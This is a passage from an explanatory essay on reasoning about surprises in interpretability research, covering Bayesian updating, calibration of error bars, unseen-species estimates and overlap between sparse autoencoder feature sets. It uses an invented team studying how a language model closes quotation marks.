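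Another reply is that evidence about a particular case can outweigh the general record. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) argues that scientists may eventually gain evidence that no plausible alternatives remain in a particular domain. This is already partly possible in a very small network. If a network has ten parts that can each be switched on or off, researchers can test all 1,024 combinations on a chosen set of inputs. Rival explanations could still group the parts differently, but they would have to agree with every result.

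Nobody can search a large language model so completely, but some evidence is still much stronger than ruling out alternatives. Olah and colleagues tested their account of curve detectors directly by setting connection weights by hand, and they obtained something like the original detectors. A rival account would have to explain why this reconstruction worked. Stanford's argument is strongest where a team accepted an explanation because it could not think of another.

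Defenders of current theories also point out that new theories rarely replace old ones entirely. If the team's five components turn out to be among the thirty, the old account was partly right. According to Ruhmkorff, Stanford responds that this helps only if people can tell in advance which parts of a theory will survive. Before the study, the team would have needed a reason to trust its list of five components more than its belief that the list was complete. It might have had one if it had tested each component separately but never looked for others.

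### Predicted, or patched afterwards

Even a result that contradicts a theory does not show that scientists should give it up. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared set of assumptions, methods and model solutions. There are always anomalies, results that contradict what the paradigm leads scientists to expect, and scientists usually explain them later or set them aside. Scientists lose confidence in the paradigm when anomalies persist, especially if they affect its central assumptions. Even then, Kuhn thought, scientists keep the paradigm until they have a replacement.

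Researchers who expect simple behaviours to have small circuits would treat a single mechanism with thirty components as an ordinary anomaly. They might suspect the threshold, the choice of unit or something peculiar about punctuation. If they found similarly large mechanisms for dates, plurals and rhymes, and better methods did not change the result, they would have reason to doubt the expectation itself. Kuhn's account also explains why anomalies can accumulate without anyone treating them as serious. Researchers use a paradigm to judge which results to take seriously, so they may treat evidence against it as a problem they have not solved yet.

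Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who wanted a clearer test, looked at how theories change in response to such results. In his account, a research programme is a series of theories with a common core, which scientists can legitimately protect by adjusting other assumptions. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if scientists only make adjustments after each awkward result and the adjustments predict nothing new.

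The team could respond to its result in either way. It could say that simple behaviours have small circuits except when punctuation is involved, which fits the 30 components but predicts nothing else. Or it could say that five components produce the behaviour and the other 25 are backups. The team can test this second explanation, because switching off one of the five should make some backups more active, while switching off a backup alone should change almost nothing. If the team writes these predictions down and they come true, it has learned more from the surprise than the correct number of components. If they fail and the team then proposes a second layer of backups, its original idea looks worse.

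It matters whether an explanation came before or after the result, because an explanation written to fit a result will fit it whether or not it is true. Firestein has advised scientists to form hypotheses after collecting data, since they fall in love with their ideas and begin to see the data in ways that support them. That danger is real, but a hypothesis formed after the data still has to pass a test on new data. The thirty components may suggest the idea of backups, but a different experiment has to test it.

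Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme can recover, so his standard could not settle when scientists should give up on one. Another philosopher of science, Paul Feyerabend, objected that a rule with no time limit gives them no real guidance. An outsider can still use the standard to decide how far to trust the team's next account, by checking how many of the team's earlier revisions made new predictions and how many of those predictions failed.

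## How probability theory treats a surprise

Lakatos offered a way to judge how scientists respond to a surprise, but no way to calculate how much their confidence should change. Probability theory makes that calculation possible, as long as people can put numbers on what they believed beforehand. Here a probability is a degree of belief, so someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.9 considers it nine times as likely to be true as false.

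The calculation uses Bayes' rule. For a claim *H* and a result *E*,

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

P(*H*), the prior, is the probability of the claim before anyone has seen the result, and P(*H* | *E*), the posterior, is its probability afterwards. P(*E* | *H*) is the probability of the result if the claim is true. P(*E*) is the overall probability of the result, allowing for the claim being true or false.

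Suppose the invented team starts out 90% confident that the mechanism for closing quotation marks is small. It runs a quick test that has a 0.1 probability of coming out positive if the mechanism is small and a 0.9 probability if it is large. The overall probability of a positive result is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the result is positive, the team's confidence that the mechanism is small falls to 0.09/0.18, or 50%.

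The calculation is quicker with odds. The team began with odds of nine to one in favour of a small mechanism, and the result is nine times as likely if the mechanism is large, so the odds are now even. The change depends only on that ratio, not on how improbable the result was. Suppose the team had instead found the components in layers 3, 11, 12 and 20, a pattern nobody would have predicted. If that pattern is equally improbable for small and large mechanisms, the odds stay at nine to one. Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, likewise remark that an unlikely event need not change one's view of the candidate models.

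### Conservation of expected evidence

The test had an 82% chance of coming out negative, which would have raised the team's confidence to 0.81/0.82, or 98.8%. Before running it, the team could therefore expect one of two future levels of confidence, and their average, weighted by how likely each was, is

0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.9

The average of the two possible updated confidences, weighted by the probability of each result, always equals the starting confidence, P(*H*). By Bayes' rule, P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) is the probability that the claim is true and the result occurs. The matching term for a negative result is the probability that the claim is true and the result does not occur. These two cases cover every way for the claim to be true, so their probabilities add up to P(*H*).

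Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gave this principle its name. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, prove the same thing for quantities that can take any value. For example, a risk assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that a chemical's danger exceeds some level must also think there is exactly a 5% chance that perfect information would show that it does. Someone who already knew which way the evidence would change their estimate should have changed it in that direction before seeing the evidence.

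The principle allows the possible gain and loss in confidence to differ in size. The team would probably gain a little confidence (8.8 percentage points), but had a small chance of losing much more (40 points). This is normal for anyone who is already confident, since most tests will go as they expect and they will learn little from them.

People break the rule when they count every outcome in favour of the same claim. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published a protest in 1631. An accused woman's bad life was taken as proof of her guilt, but so was a good life, because witches were thought to try to seem virtuous. Spee heard both halves of this argument because he attended many trials, whereas someone who attended only one would have heard just one half.

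A claim about interpretability can fail in the same way. Suppose someone says that finding thirty components shows that the field's methods work, because they revealed something unexpected. They must then accept that finding the predicted five would have been evidence against the methods. If they would also have counted five as support, because the prediction succeeded, then finding thirty gives them no evidence about the methods. The same rule applies to pessimists. If a surprise is evidence that researchers don't understand a model, then a result they predicted is evidence, though perhaps weak, that they do.

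The team can be nearly sure before the study that it will know more about quotation marks afterward, whatever it finds, so a surprising result is hardly evidence for that claim. The team would also have learned something if it had found five components, so the fact that it learned something can't be the reason to think this particular finding is good news.

### Evidence that leaves people less certain

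The team can also expect to end up more certain, without knowing which answer it will be more certain of. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p* of "yes", it is

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is measured in bits. On a question with two possible answers, someone who is sure of the answer has an entropy of zero, and someone who thinks both answers equally likely has an entropy of one bit, the maximum.

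| | Chance of this outcome | Confidence that the mechanism is small | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| Negative result | 82% | 98.8% | 0.10 bits |
| Positive result | 18% | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| Average after the test | | 90% | 0.26 bits |

The test was worth running because, on average, it would cut the team's uncertainty almost in half. The surprising result more than doubled it instead, though nothing was wrong with the test or the reasoning. The team had been fairly sure that the mechanism was small, and moving to even odds was the correct response to what it saw. That move may still have taken the team further from the truth, since there is a 50% chance that the mechanism is small and the result was misleading.

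Hammitt and Shlyakhter state the general rule using variance, another measure of uncertainty, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a yes-or-no question. The variance before an experiment equals the average variance afterwards plus the variance of the new estimate. For the team, 0.09 = 0.055 + 0.035. Since the variance of the new estimate can't be negative, uncertainty never rises on average, though it can rise in a particular case.

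The last term also equals the average squared change in the team's confidence. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) uses this link to test whether people revise their beliefs sensibly. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, movement in beliefs and reduction in uncertainty are equal on average. Such a person therefore rarely keeps changing their mind by large amounts while staying uncertain.

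Suppose the team's confidence that the mechanism is small goes from 90% to 50%, back to 90%, down to 50% and up to 90% again. Squaring each swing gives 0.4² = 0.16, for a total of 0.64. But for someone who starts at 90%, this total should average only 0.09 by the time the question is settled. Since the total can't be negative, it can reach 0.64 or more at most 0.09/0.64 of the time, or about one time in seven. One such history could be bad luck. If the team's beliefs about most mechanisms looked like this, the team would be overreacting to each new result, or its initial 90% would have been far too confident. An outsider could notice this without knowing how large any of the mechanisms are.

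### How one error bears on other estimates

When the team found thirty components instead of five, it estimated its coverage at 40% if its other size estimates were right and 10% if they were wrong too. The team can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the finding should lower its confidence in those other estimates.

Let the team give a probability of 10% to the claim "all our size estimates are too low". If the claim is true, every mechanism it studies will turn out far larger than it estimated. If the claim is false, any one mechanism still has a 5% chance of being that odd, for reasons of its own. The team then finds one odd mechanism. Its probability for the shared error becomes

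0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.69

A second odd mechanism raises it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05²), or 98%. The first surprise alone raises the team's estimate of the chance that the next mechanism will be odd from 14.5% to 71%. One bad estimate can therefore discredit many others if the team already had some suspicion that they shared a fault.

These figures assume that a shared error would affect every mechanism. If it made only 60% of them odd, one surprise would raise the probability of a shared error from 10% to 57%, and a second would raise it to 94%. An ordinary first result would instead lower it from 10% to about 4%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. The figures also assume that, without a shared error, one surprise doesn't make another more likely. If the team counted both mechanisms with the same faulty threshold, the two surprises might share a cause unrelated to its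 size estimates.

How the result reached the reader matters even more. Suppose the team studied 50 mechanisms and reported only an odd one. Without any shared error, the chance of finding at least one odd mechanism among 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. With a shared error it is 100%. The team was almost bound to have something odd to report either way, so a reader's probability for the shared error should rise only from 10% to

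0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.92) = 0.11

If the team had studied ten mechanisms, the figure would be 22%. Two readers of the same paper who agree on the prior can still reach 69% and 11%, because one thinks the team studied a single mechanism and the other thinks it chose the strangest of fifty. A full list of the mechanisms studied would settle the disagreement. If three out of fifty were odd, that would be about what one would expect without any shared error, and the 47 ordinary ones would rule out an error that affects all fifty.

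Selection can also hide surprises, as physicists learned from the speed of light. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* describes how measurements between 1935 and 1941 settled on a value about 17 kilometres per second below the one accepted today. In 1935, a team completing an experiment begun by Albert Michelson published 299,774 km/s. Later results, some from different methods, were 299,771 and 299,776. The physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776, give or take 4. After the Second World War, new measurements gave values between 299,792 and 299,796.

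Looking back in 1957, Birge noted that eight results from six investigators, using four completely different methods, had agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated errors predicted. He suggested that a new apparatus always has faults that push its results far from the accepted value. The investigator finds and corrects these faults, but stops looking once the result is close to everyone else's. Each result then seems to confirm the earlier ones, although it partly depends on them.

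Engineers outside the field, who used radar to guide aircraft, found the error when the official speed of light gave them wrong distances. By 1953, the physicists who calculated the standard constants had dropped every measurement of the speed of light made before 1949. They were right to stop trusting the older results, however many there were, once they had strong evidence against the value those results shared. An interpretability team that checks each new size estimate against its previous ones could produce the same false agreement.

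### How well scientists state their own uncertainty

All these calculations depend on the numbers people put in, such as the 5% chance that a mechanism is odd for reasons specific to it. Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated scientist gives a hundred ranges and is 98% sure of each, about 98 of them contain the true value.

Physicists have published error bars for more than a century, so others can check them against later results. Henrion and Fischhoff did this for quantities such as the speed of light in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted in 2002). They introduced a "surprise index", the share of new results that differ from the old result by more than 2.3 times the old result's standard deviation. If the error bars were right and errors followed a normal distribution, the index would be 2%.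 According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter, it was about 10 to 40%.

A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review of expert judgement lists results for separate groups of measurements. In a group of 27, 41% fell inside the range that should have held half of them, and 11% were surprises. In a group of 38, exactly half fell inside the 50% range, but 27% were surprises. Anyone who checked only the 50% range would have thought the second group's error bars were perfect.

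Some of these errors have known causes. In 1912, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil. Physicists found 15 years later that his value was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In another case, six measurements of a quantity in particle physics from before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Henrion and Fischhoff report that nobody had been able to trace the difference to how the experiments were done.

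*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) found the same pattern in a much larger sample, 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and other fields. For every pair of measurements of the same thing, Bailey divided the difference by the two teams' combined uncertainty. With correct error bars and normally distributed errors, fewer than one pair in a million would disagree by more than five standard deviations. The actual share was 7.8% for physical constants, 2% for medical research and 12% for studies in which several laboratories measured the same sample without knowing what answer to expect.

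Small disagreements were much closer to what the error bars implied. Among the constants, 42% of pairs differed by more than one standard deviation, compared with an expected 32%. Scientists seem to judge their everyday errors fairly well but badly underestimate the chance of a large one. Bailey attributes large disagreements mostly to effects that nobody anticipated. At a particle collider near Geneva, for instance, current leaking from a nearby railway disturbed the magnets, and for five years nobody considered trains as a source of error.

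Experts can do better. The NRC review describes 17,514 forecasts of rain or snow by professionals in Chicago, whose stated probabilities almost perfectly matched how often it rained or snowed. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon find out whether they were right. The invented team waits months to learn whether one size estimate was correct, so it has had much less practice.

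Poor calibration changes what the team should conclude from a surprise. Suppose it thinks an unrelated oddity has a 5% chance, but it is as overconfident as some of the physicists, and the true figure is 20%. One odd mechanism then raises the probability that all its estimates are too low from 10% to 36%, and a second raises it to 74%. With the team's 5% figure, these would be 69% and 98%. Surprises that are common anyway are weaker evidence of any particular fault. But the team's other estimates are then unreliable too, with errors in both directions instead of all being too low.

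### Possibilities missing from the list

So far the team's list has always included the right answer. Awareness growth means learning of a possibility that was missing from the list, such as when someone suggests that the model closes a quotation when the speaker's style changes.

Bayes' rule alone can't account for a surprise that had a prior probability of zero. It calculates the posterior by multiplying the prior, so the probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Cromwell's rule is therefore to give every possibility at least a small probability. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017) explain in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* that the rule is named after Oliver Cromwell, who asked the leaders of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

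People don't always reason this way. Basieva and colleagues had participants read about a jewellery theft and rate how likely each person in the story was to be the thief. The owner's husband and son seemed beyond suspicion at first, but later information gave the son a strong motive. In 20% of cases, participants went from a probability of zero to high confidence in a single step. Perhaps they had used zero to mean "not worth considering" rather than "impossible".

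Cromwell's advice helps only with possibilities somebody can name. The team had not thought of the style explanation, so it had given it no probability at all, not even zero. One remedy is to include a catch-all hypothesis, "something we haven't thought of". Before its experiments, the team might have given 54% to the idea that the model looks back for the latest quotation mark, 27% to counting marks, 9% to a signal carried forward from the opening mark, and 10% to the catch-all.

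When somebody proposes the style explanation, the team can give it part of the catch-all's probability, say 5 of the 10 percentage points, and leave the other explanations unchanged. The team then tests a sentence whose style changes in the middle of a quotation, and the model closes the quotation there. If this result had a probability of 0.9 under the style explanation and 0.05 under every other, the probability of the style explanation rises from 5% to 49%. A new idea can therefore become a serious contender after one good test, provided the team had reserved some probability for explanations it hadn't thought of.

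A catch-all has two limits. As Basieva and colleagues note, reserving some belief for unlisted possibilities doesn't produce the missing idea. A catch-all also makes no definite predictions. Suppose the team gives its catch-all a probability of 10%, then gets a result that has a probability of only 2% under each of its three explanations. To update, the team needs the probability of this result under "something else", which it can only guess. If it guesses 20%, the catch-all rises to 53%, but if it guesses 5%, the catch-all rises to 22%. The team can conclude that its list may be incomplete, but it can't say precisely how likely that is.

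### What should stay fixed when the list grows

A team that reserved no probability for unforeseen explanations must take the probability for a new one from the old ones. Reverse Bayesianism requires the ratios among the old probabilities to stay the same. Suppose the team had assigned 60% to looking back, 30% to counting and 10% to the forward signal, and now wants to give 40% to the style explanation. The team is free to choose the 40%, but it must then split the remaining 60% in the same proportions as before, which gives 36%, 18% and 6%.

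The reasoning is that hearing of a fourth explanation gives no reason to prefer one of the first three. Polson and Sokolov find that the ratios between the old models also stay the same in ordinary Bayesian statistics. The posterior of each model is its prior times the probability it gives to the data, divided by P(*E*), the overall probability of the data. Adding a model changes P(*E*), but P(*E*) is the same for every model, so it cancels from the ratio between any two old ones. They call this step "extending the conversation", a phrase from the statistician Dennis Lindley. The argument shows that the arithmetic doesn't force the ratios to change, but it assumes that the new idea doesn't alter the old priors or how the old data are interpreted.

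A discovery can rightly change the relative probabilities of possibilities a person had already considered. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) gives the example of a patient who may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor then tells him that, according to new research, C has two variants, and that his tests rule out the second. The patient had never heard of the variants, so he had no prior probability for this news. If he gives each variant half of C's probability and then removes the second, he ends up with 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A is still twice as likely as B, because the news wasn't about either of them, but C has gone from being as likely as B to half as likely as B.

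Piermont's general rule is that the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities may change only if the evidence contradicts part of one of them, and a possibility the evidence leaves intact can't become less likely relative to one it partly contradicts. This rule is stricter than letting people revise their probabilities freely but looser than reverse Bayesianism. It doesn't specify how the patient should divide the probability of C between its variants, and a different division would give different final numbers.

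Some discoveries affect every old possibility at once. The team's three explanations all assumed that the model uses a single procedure. If it turns out to use one procedure in dialogue and another in news reports, each explanation is partly false but may still be partly true. For example, the model may count, but only in news reports. Piermont shows that in such cases, possibilities that had zero probability before must still have zero, but any other change is allowed. He compares this to a paradigm shift because it changes how people see everything they had previously considered.

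The style explanation could also change the ratios for another reason. Suppose the team favored the looking-back explanation over the counting explanation by two to one because of an experiment in which every sentence changed style exactly where the quotation ended. Once somebody mentions style, the team can see that the experiment didn't separate those two explanations, and the ratio should move back towards even. A defender of reverse Bayesianism could correctly reply that the ratio changes because the experiment was flawed, not because the list of explanations has grown. But in practice the team notices the flaw only when it thinks of the new explanation, so if it automatically keeps its old ratios after a strange finding, those ratios may be wrong.

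The team also has to decide how much probability to leave in its catch-all. If it moves all 10 points to the style explanation, it has none left for the next unlisted idea, as though the list were complete. If it shares Stanford's worry about unconceived alternatives, it might refill the catch-all to 10% or raise it to 20%. Neither Bayes' rule nor reverse Bayesianism determines that number, so the team would need evidence about how often possibilities it had not listed turn up.

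## Estimating how much remains undiscovered

The invented team still has to decide how much probability to reserve for explanations it hasn't thought of. Zabell (1992) describes the general problem of an outcome "for which no slot has been provided". Smithson (2019) notes in *Incompletely Known Sample Spaces* that there are very few guidelines for forming beliefs when the list of possibilities is incomplete. Smithson looks for ideas in biology, among other fields, because biologists estimate how many species live in a place from the ones they have caught.

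Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) retell the best-known case in *Estimating the number of unseen species*. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species only once, 74 twice and 44 three times. He then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Although Corbet had no data on species he had never seen, his counts of rarely caught species could help answer the question. If many species turned up only once, others had probably escaped the traps by chance. If he had caught every species at least twenty times, he would have had little reason to expect new ones.

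### The Good–Turing estimate

*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) mentions that I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on the same problem while breaking codes in the Second World War. Their method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind.

Suppose someone has made *n* observations, all in the same way, so that their order doesn't matter. Shuffle them and pretend that the last one has only just arrived. It would have been new if no other observation was of the same kind, which means that its kind occurs exactly once in the whole set. If *f*₁ kinds occur exactly once, the chance that one of them comes last is *f*₁/*n*. The real next observation will follow *n* others instead of *n* − 1, which makes little difference when *n* is large. So

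chance that the next observation is new ≈ *f*₁/*n*

Suppose the team has now studied 40 behaviours of one model and sorted them by the kind of mechanism it found.

| Kind of mechanism | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Small circuit | 18 |
| Small circuit with backups | 9 |
| Separate procedures for different kinds of text | 5 |
| Memorised phrases | 3 |
| Hundreds of components with tiny effects | 2 |
| Running count | 1 |
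| Comparison with a stored template | 1 |
| Detection of changes in style | 1 |

Three kinds of mechanism occur only once in the team's record of 40 behaviours, so the chance that the next behaviour has a new kind of mechanism is about 3/40, or 7.5%. The team can use this as the probability of its catch-all hypothesis. The estimate is rough, because with slightly different luck the team might have seen one such kind or five.

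The estimate also depends on how the team categorizes its results. If a colleague groups the last three rows as "other", no kind occurs exactly once, and the estimate drops to zero even though the team has learned nothing new. The team should therefore choose its categories before counting.

### Shakespeare's unused words

A 7.5% chance of novelty doesn't tell the team how many kinds it has missed. There could be one fairly common kind or a thousand very rare ones. In 1956, Good and G. H. Toulmin found a formula for the number of new kinds that a second search of the same size would reveal. Take a species that enters the traps λ times on average in two years. If catches are independent of one another, the chance of missing it in the first two years and catching it in the next two is

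*e*^−λ (1 − *e*^−λ) = *e*^−λ λ − *e*^−λ λ²/2! + *e*^−λ λ³/3! − …

The terms on the right are the chances of catching the species exactly once, exactly twice, exactly three times and so on. Adding them up over all species gives

expected number of new kinds ≈ *f*₁ − *f*₂ + *f*₃ − *f*₄ + …

For Corbet's butterflies, the sum 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on comes to 75 new species. For the team's table, it is 3 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 4 new kinds in another 40 behaviours. That is too high to be consistent with the Good–Turing figure, because a 7.5% chance of a new kind per behaviour would give three in 40, and that chance can only fall as the search continues. The formula needs far more than 40 observations to be reliable.

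Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, treated each distinct word in Shakespeare's known works as a species. The works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct. He used 14,376 of these only once and 4,343 twice. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 1.6% of the words in a newly discovered work would not appear in his known works. If someone found as much writing again, the formula predicts 11,430 new distinct words, with a standard deviation of 178. An older method of Fisher's, which assumes that the word frequencies follow a particular mathematical form, gives 11,483.

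A 429-word poem that some scholars attributed to Shakespeare came to light in 1985. The formula predicted that it would contain seven new words, and it had nine. This is a weak test, because the poem is short and most experts doubt that Shakespeare wrote it. Orlitsky and colleagues ran a better test on *Hamlet*, which has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct. They applied a refined version of the formula to part of the play to predict the number of distinct words in the whole play. A fifth of the text was enough for an accurate prediction, whether they took words at random or in order from the beginning. The method also did reasonably well with a fifth of the data on bacteria from human skin.

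Efron and Thisted also estimated that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words he never used, and they explained why nobody can give a maximum. He could have known another million words, each so rare that he would use it once in a million volumes the size of his collected works. On average, only one of them would appear in the works we have, so the counts would look almost the same. Similarly, the team's table can't rule out a huge number of mechanisms that each operate on one input in a billion.

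This problem remains even when a method fits the data well. Fisher's method matched Shakespeare's word counts extremely well, yet the fitted model implied that he knew infinitely many words. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that the largest future search for which any method can predict reliably, measured as a multiple of the past search, grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of observations. To roughly double that multiple, the team would have to square its sample, from 40 behaviours to 1,600.

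All of these estimates assume that future observations will resemble past ones. Efron and Thisted did not expect their figures to hold if the new works were business letters. A team that began with simple behaviours such as punctuation, because they were easiest to study, can't use its table to predict what it will find in legal reasoning.

The definition of a kind matters here too. Efron and Thisted counted "girl" and "girls" as different words. Dispositio's *Shakespearean Mythbusting I* points out that counting only dictionary headwords shrinks Shakespeare's vocabulary from about 30,000 words to between 17,000 and 20,000.

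### De Morgan's rule

The Good–Turing estimate is no help at the start of a project. After one study, the only kind seen so far has occurred once, so the estimate is 100%. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule in 1838 that combines the number of observations with a prior expectation. In its modern form, after *n* observations,

chance that the next observation is new = θ/(*n* + θ)

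In *Predicting the Unpredictable Under Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2022) explains θ with an imaginary urn. At first, the urn holds only a black ball, which stands for novelty and has weight θ. Whoever draws the black ball puts it back and adds a ball of a new colour. Whoever draws a coloured ball puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The black ball never gets heavier, so the coloured balls gradually outweigh it. θ therefore expresses how strongly someone expects novelty before looking, and a larger θ takes more observations to outweigh. De Morgan's own rule had θ = 1. The version that allows other values comes from 1972 work on population genetics.

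| θ | Chance of a new kind after 10 studies | After 40 studies | Kinds expected in 40 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 2% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 23% | 7% | 8.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 20% | 16.5 |

The team found eight kinds in 40 studies, close to what someone who assumed θ = 3 would have expected. That person would now estimate a 7% chance of a new kind in the next study, almost the same as the Good–Turing figure.

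For a fixed θ, however, the chance of novelty falls at the same pace whatever the team finds. With θ = 3 it is 7% after 40 studies, even if all 40 revealed a different kind of mechanism. Someone who uses the rule in this form has assumed from the start that surprises will become rarer. Schipper also describes an extended rule in which past novelties count as evidence of more to come. If *k* is the number of kinds found so far, and α is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, the chance of a new kind is

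(α*k* + θ)/(*n* + θ)

With θ = 3 and α = 0.5, the team would give a 16% chance to a new kind after finding eight kinds, and 30% if it had found twenty. Both versions leave the ratios among the old kinds' probabilities unchanged when a new kind appears, as reverse Bayesianism requires. But α and θ are still judgements, so two careful people can choose different values.

### Searching the same place twice

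Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use it to count animals they can't find all at once. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose the first search finds *n*₁ items, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* items turn up in both. If the second search is equally likely to find any item, whether or not the first one found it, then the share of the first catch that it finds again, *m*/*n*₁, should be about the same as its share of the whole population, *n*₂/*T*. Solving for the total gives

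*T* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂/*m*

If two searches find 1,000 items each and have 300 in common, the estimated total is 1,000 × 1,000/300, or about 3,333. Together they found 1,700 items, so an estimated 1,633 remain undiscovered. Each search found about 30% of the estimated total, which is also the share of its items that the other search found.

This looks like a way to get the total number of things there are to explain, which coverage calculations need. Sparse autoencoders are an obvious place to try it. Their training starts from random numbers, so researchers can train two on the same model with different starting numbers and treat them as two searches for the model's features.

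### How much two autoencoders have in common

Studies disagree about how much the random start affects the features an autoencoder learns. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two random starts and reported that training was robust to the choice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. An algorithm then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, and if the two features' encoder directions and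 decoder directions were each within about 45 degrees of each other.

Only 42% of the features were shared. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%. This is the same overlap as in the example with 1,000 items, so the formula gives an estimated total of about 437,000 features. Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good predictor of where it would be active.

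The figure of 437,000 is unreliable, though, because the formula assumes that all features are equally easy to find. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, so this assumption can be checked. If each run had a 42% chance of finding any given feature, the chance that eight other runs would all miss it would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. In fact, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Some features turn up in nearly every run and others in hardly any. The features that were active least often were generally the least likely to reappear.

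The estimated total is too low when some items are easier to find than others. Suppose both searches always find the same 250 easy items. Each also finds 750 hard items, with only 50 in common. The overlap is still 300, but applying the formula to the hard items alone gives 750 × 750/50 = 11,250. Adding the easy items brings the total to 11,500, so each search has found about 9% of the items instead of 30%.

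The Good–Turing argument doesn't require every feature to be equally likely to be found, and it applies directly to the nine runs. Any of the runs could have come last, and about 35% of its features would have been missing from the other eight. A tenth run should therefore find nearly as many new features, or about 11,000. Nine searches with the same tool on one layer of a small model were far from finding every feature.

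Some features are much more likely to be found than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on a layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and 10% in at most 5%. If all features had been equally easy to find, nearly all of them would have reappeared in roughly 65 to 85% of runs.

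The 10% of features that rarely reappeared seem to matter less. They were active on 0.18% of words and word fragments, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and many responded to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. So a list of features can leave out many entries and still include most of what the model relies on, but it could miss a dangerous behaviour that occurs only rarely.

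### When two runs divide one concept differently

Capture–recapture also assumes that searchers can recognise an item when they see it again. Two autoencoders might split the same information into different features, as two people might divide the colours between blue and green into different shades. The matching procedure would then count the same information as two unrelated features.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but as a group they occupied much the same region of the space of possible activations in every run. To see whether this could explain the missing matches, the researchers made artificial data from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly every time. Features from the plane reappeared in only about a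 quarter of runs, although the runs recovered something close to the plane. The researchers say this shows that the explanation can work, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

Missed matches make the estimated total too high. If the two searches of 1,000 items had 500 in common but the procedure matched only 300, the true total would be 2,000 instead of the estimated 3,333, and each search would have covered 50% of it. Unequal chances of being found make the estimate too low. We therefore can't infer coverage from overlap alone, because a measured overlap of 30% could occur with coverage of 9% or 50%.

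There may not be a fixed number of features to find. If there were, longer lists would each contain a larger share of them, so two long lists should overlap more than two short ones. But Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap shrank as they made the lists longer. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. This supports the view of Williams and colleagues that a network has no single correct list of parts.

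The overlap also depends on the type of autoencoder. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, an older design that penalises large entries instead of setting a quota had almost no unstable features, and about 80% of its features were stable. But it explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main design. A researcher could therefore raise the estimated coverage of GPT-2 by switching to a tool that describes it less accurately. The estimate also omits anything that neither run can represent, including whatever lies in the variance they leave unexplained, however well the two runs agree.

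Overlap between runs is more useful as a test of the method. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random parameters. Automatically generated descriptions of its features still scored well, but very few features reappeared from run to run. Recurrence is therefore better evidence than a convincing description that a feature reflects something the model learned.

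### Whether surprises are becoming rarer

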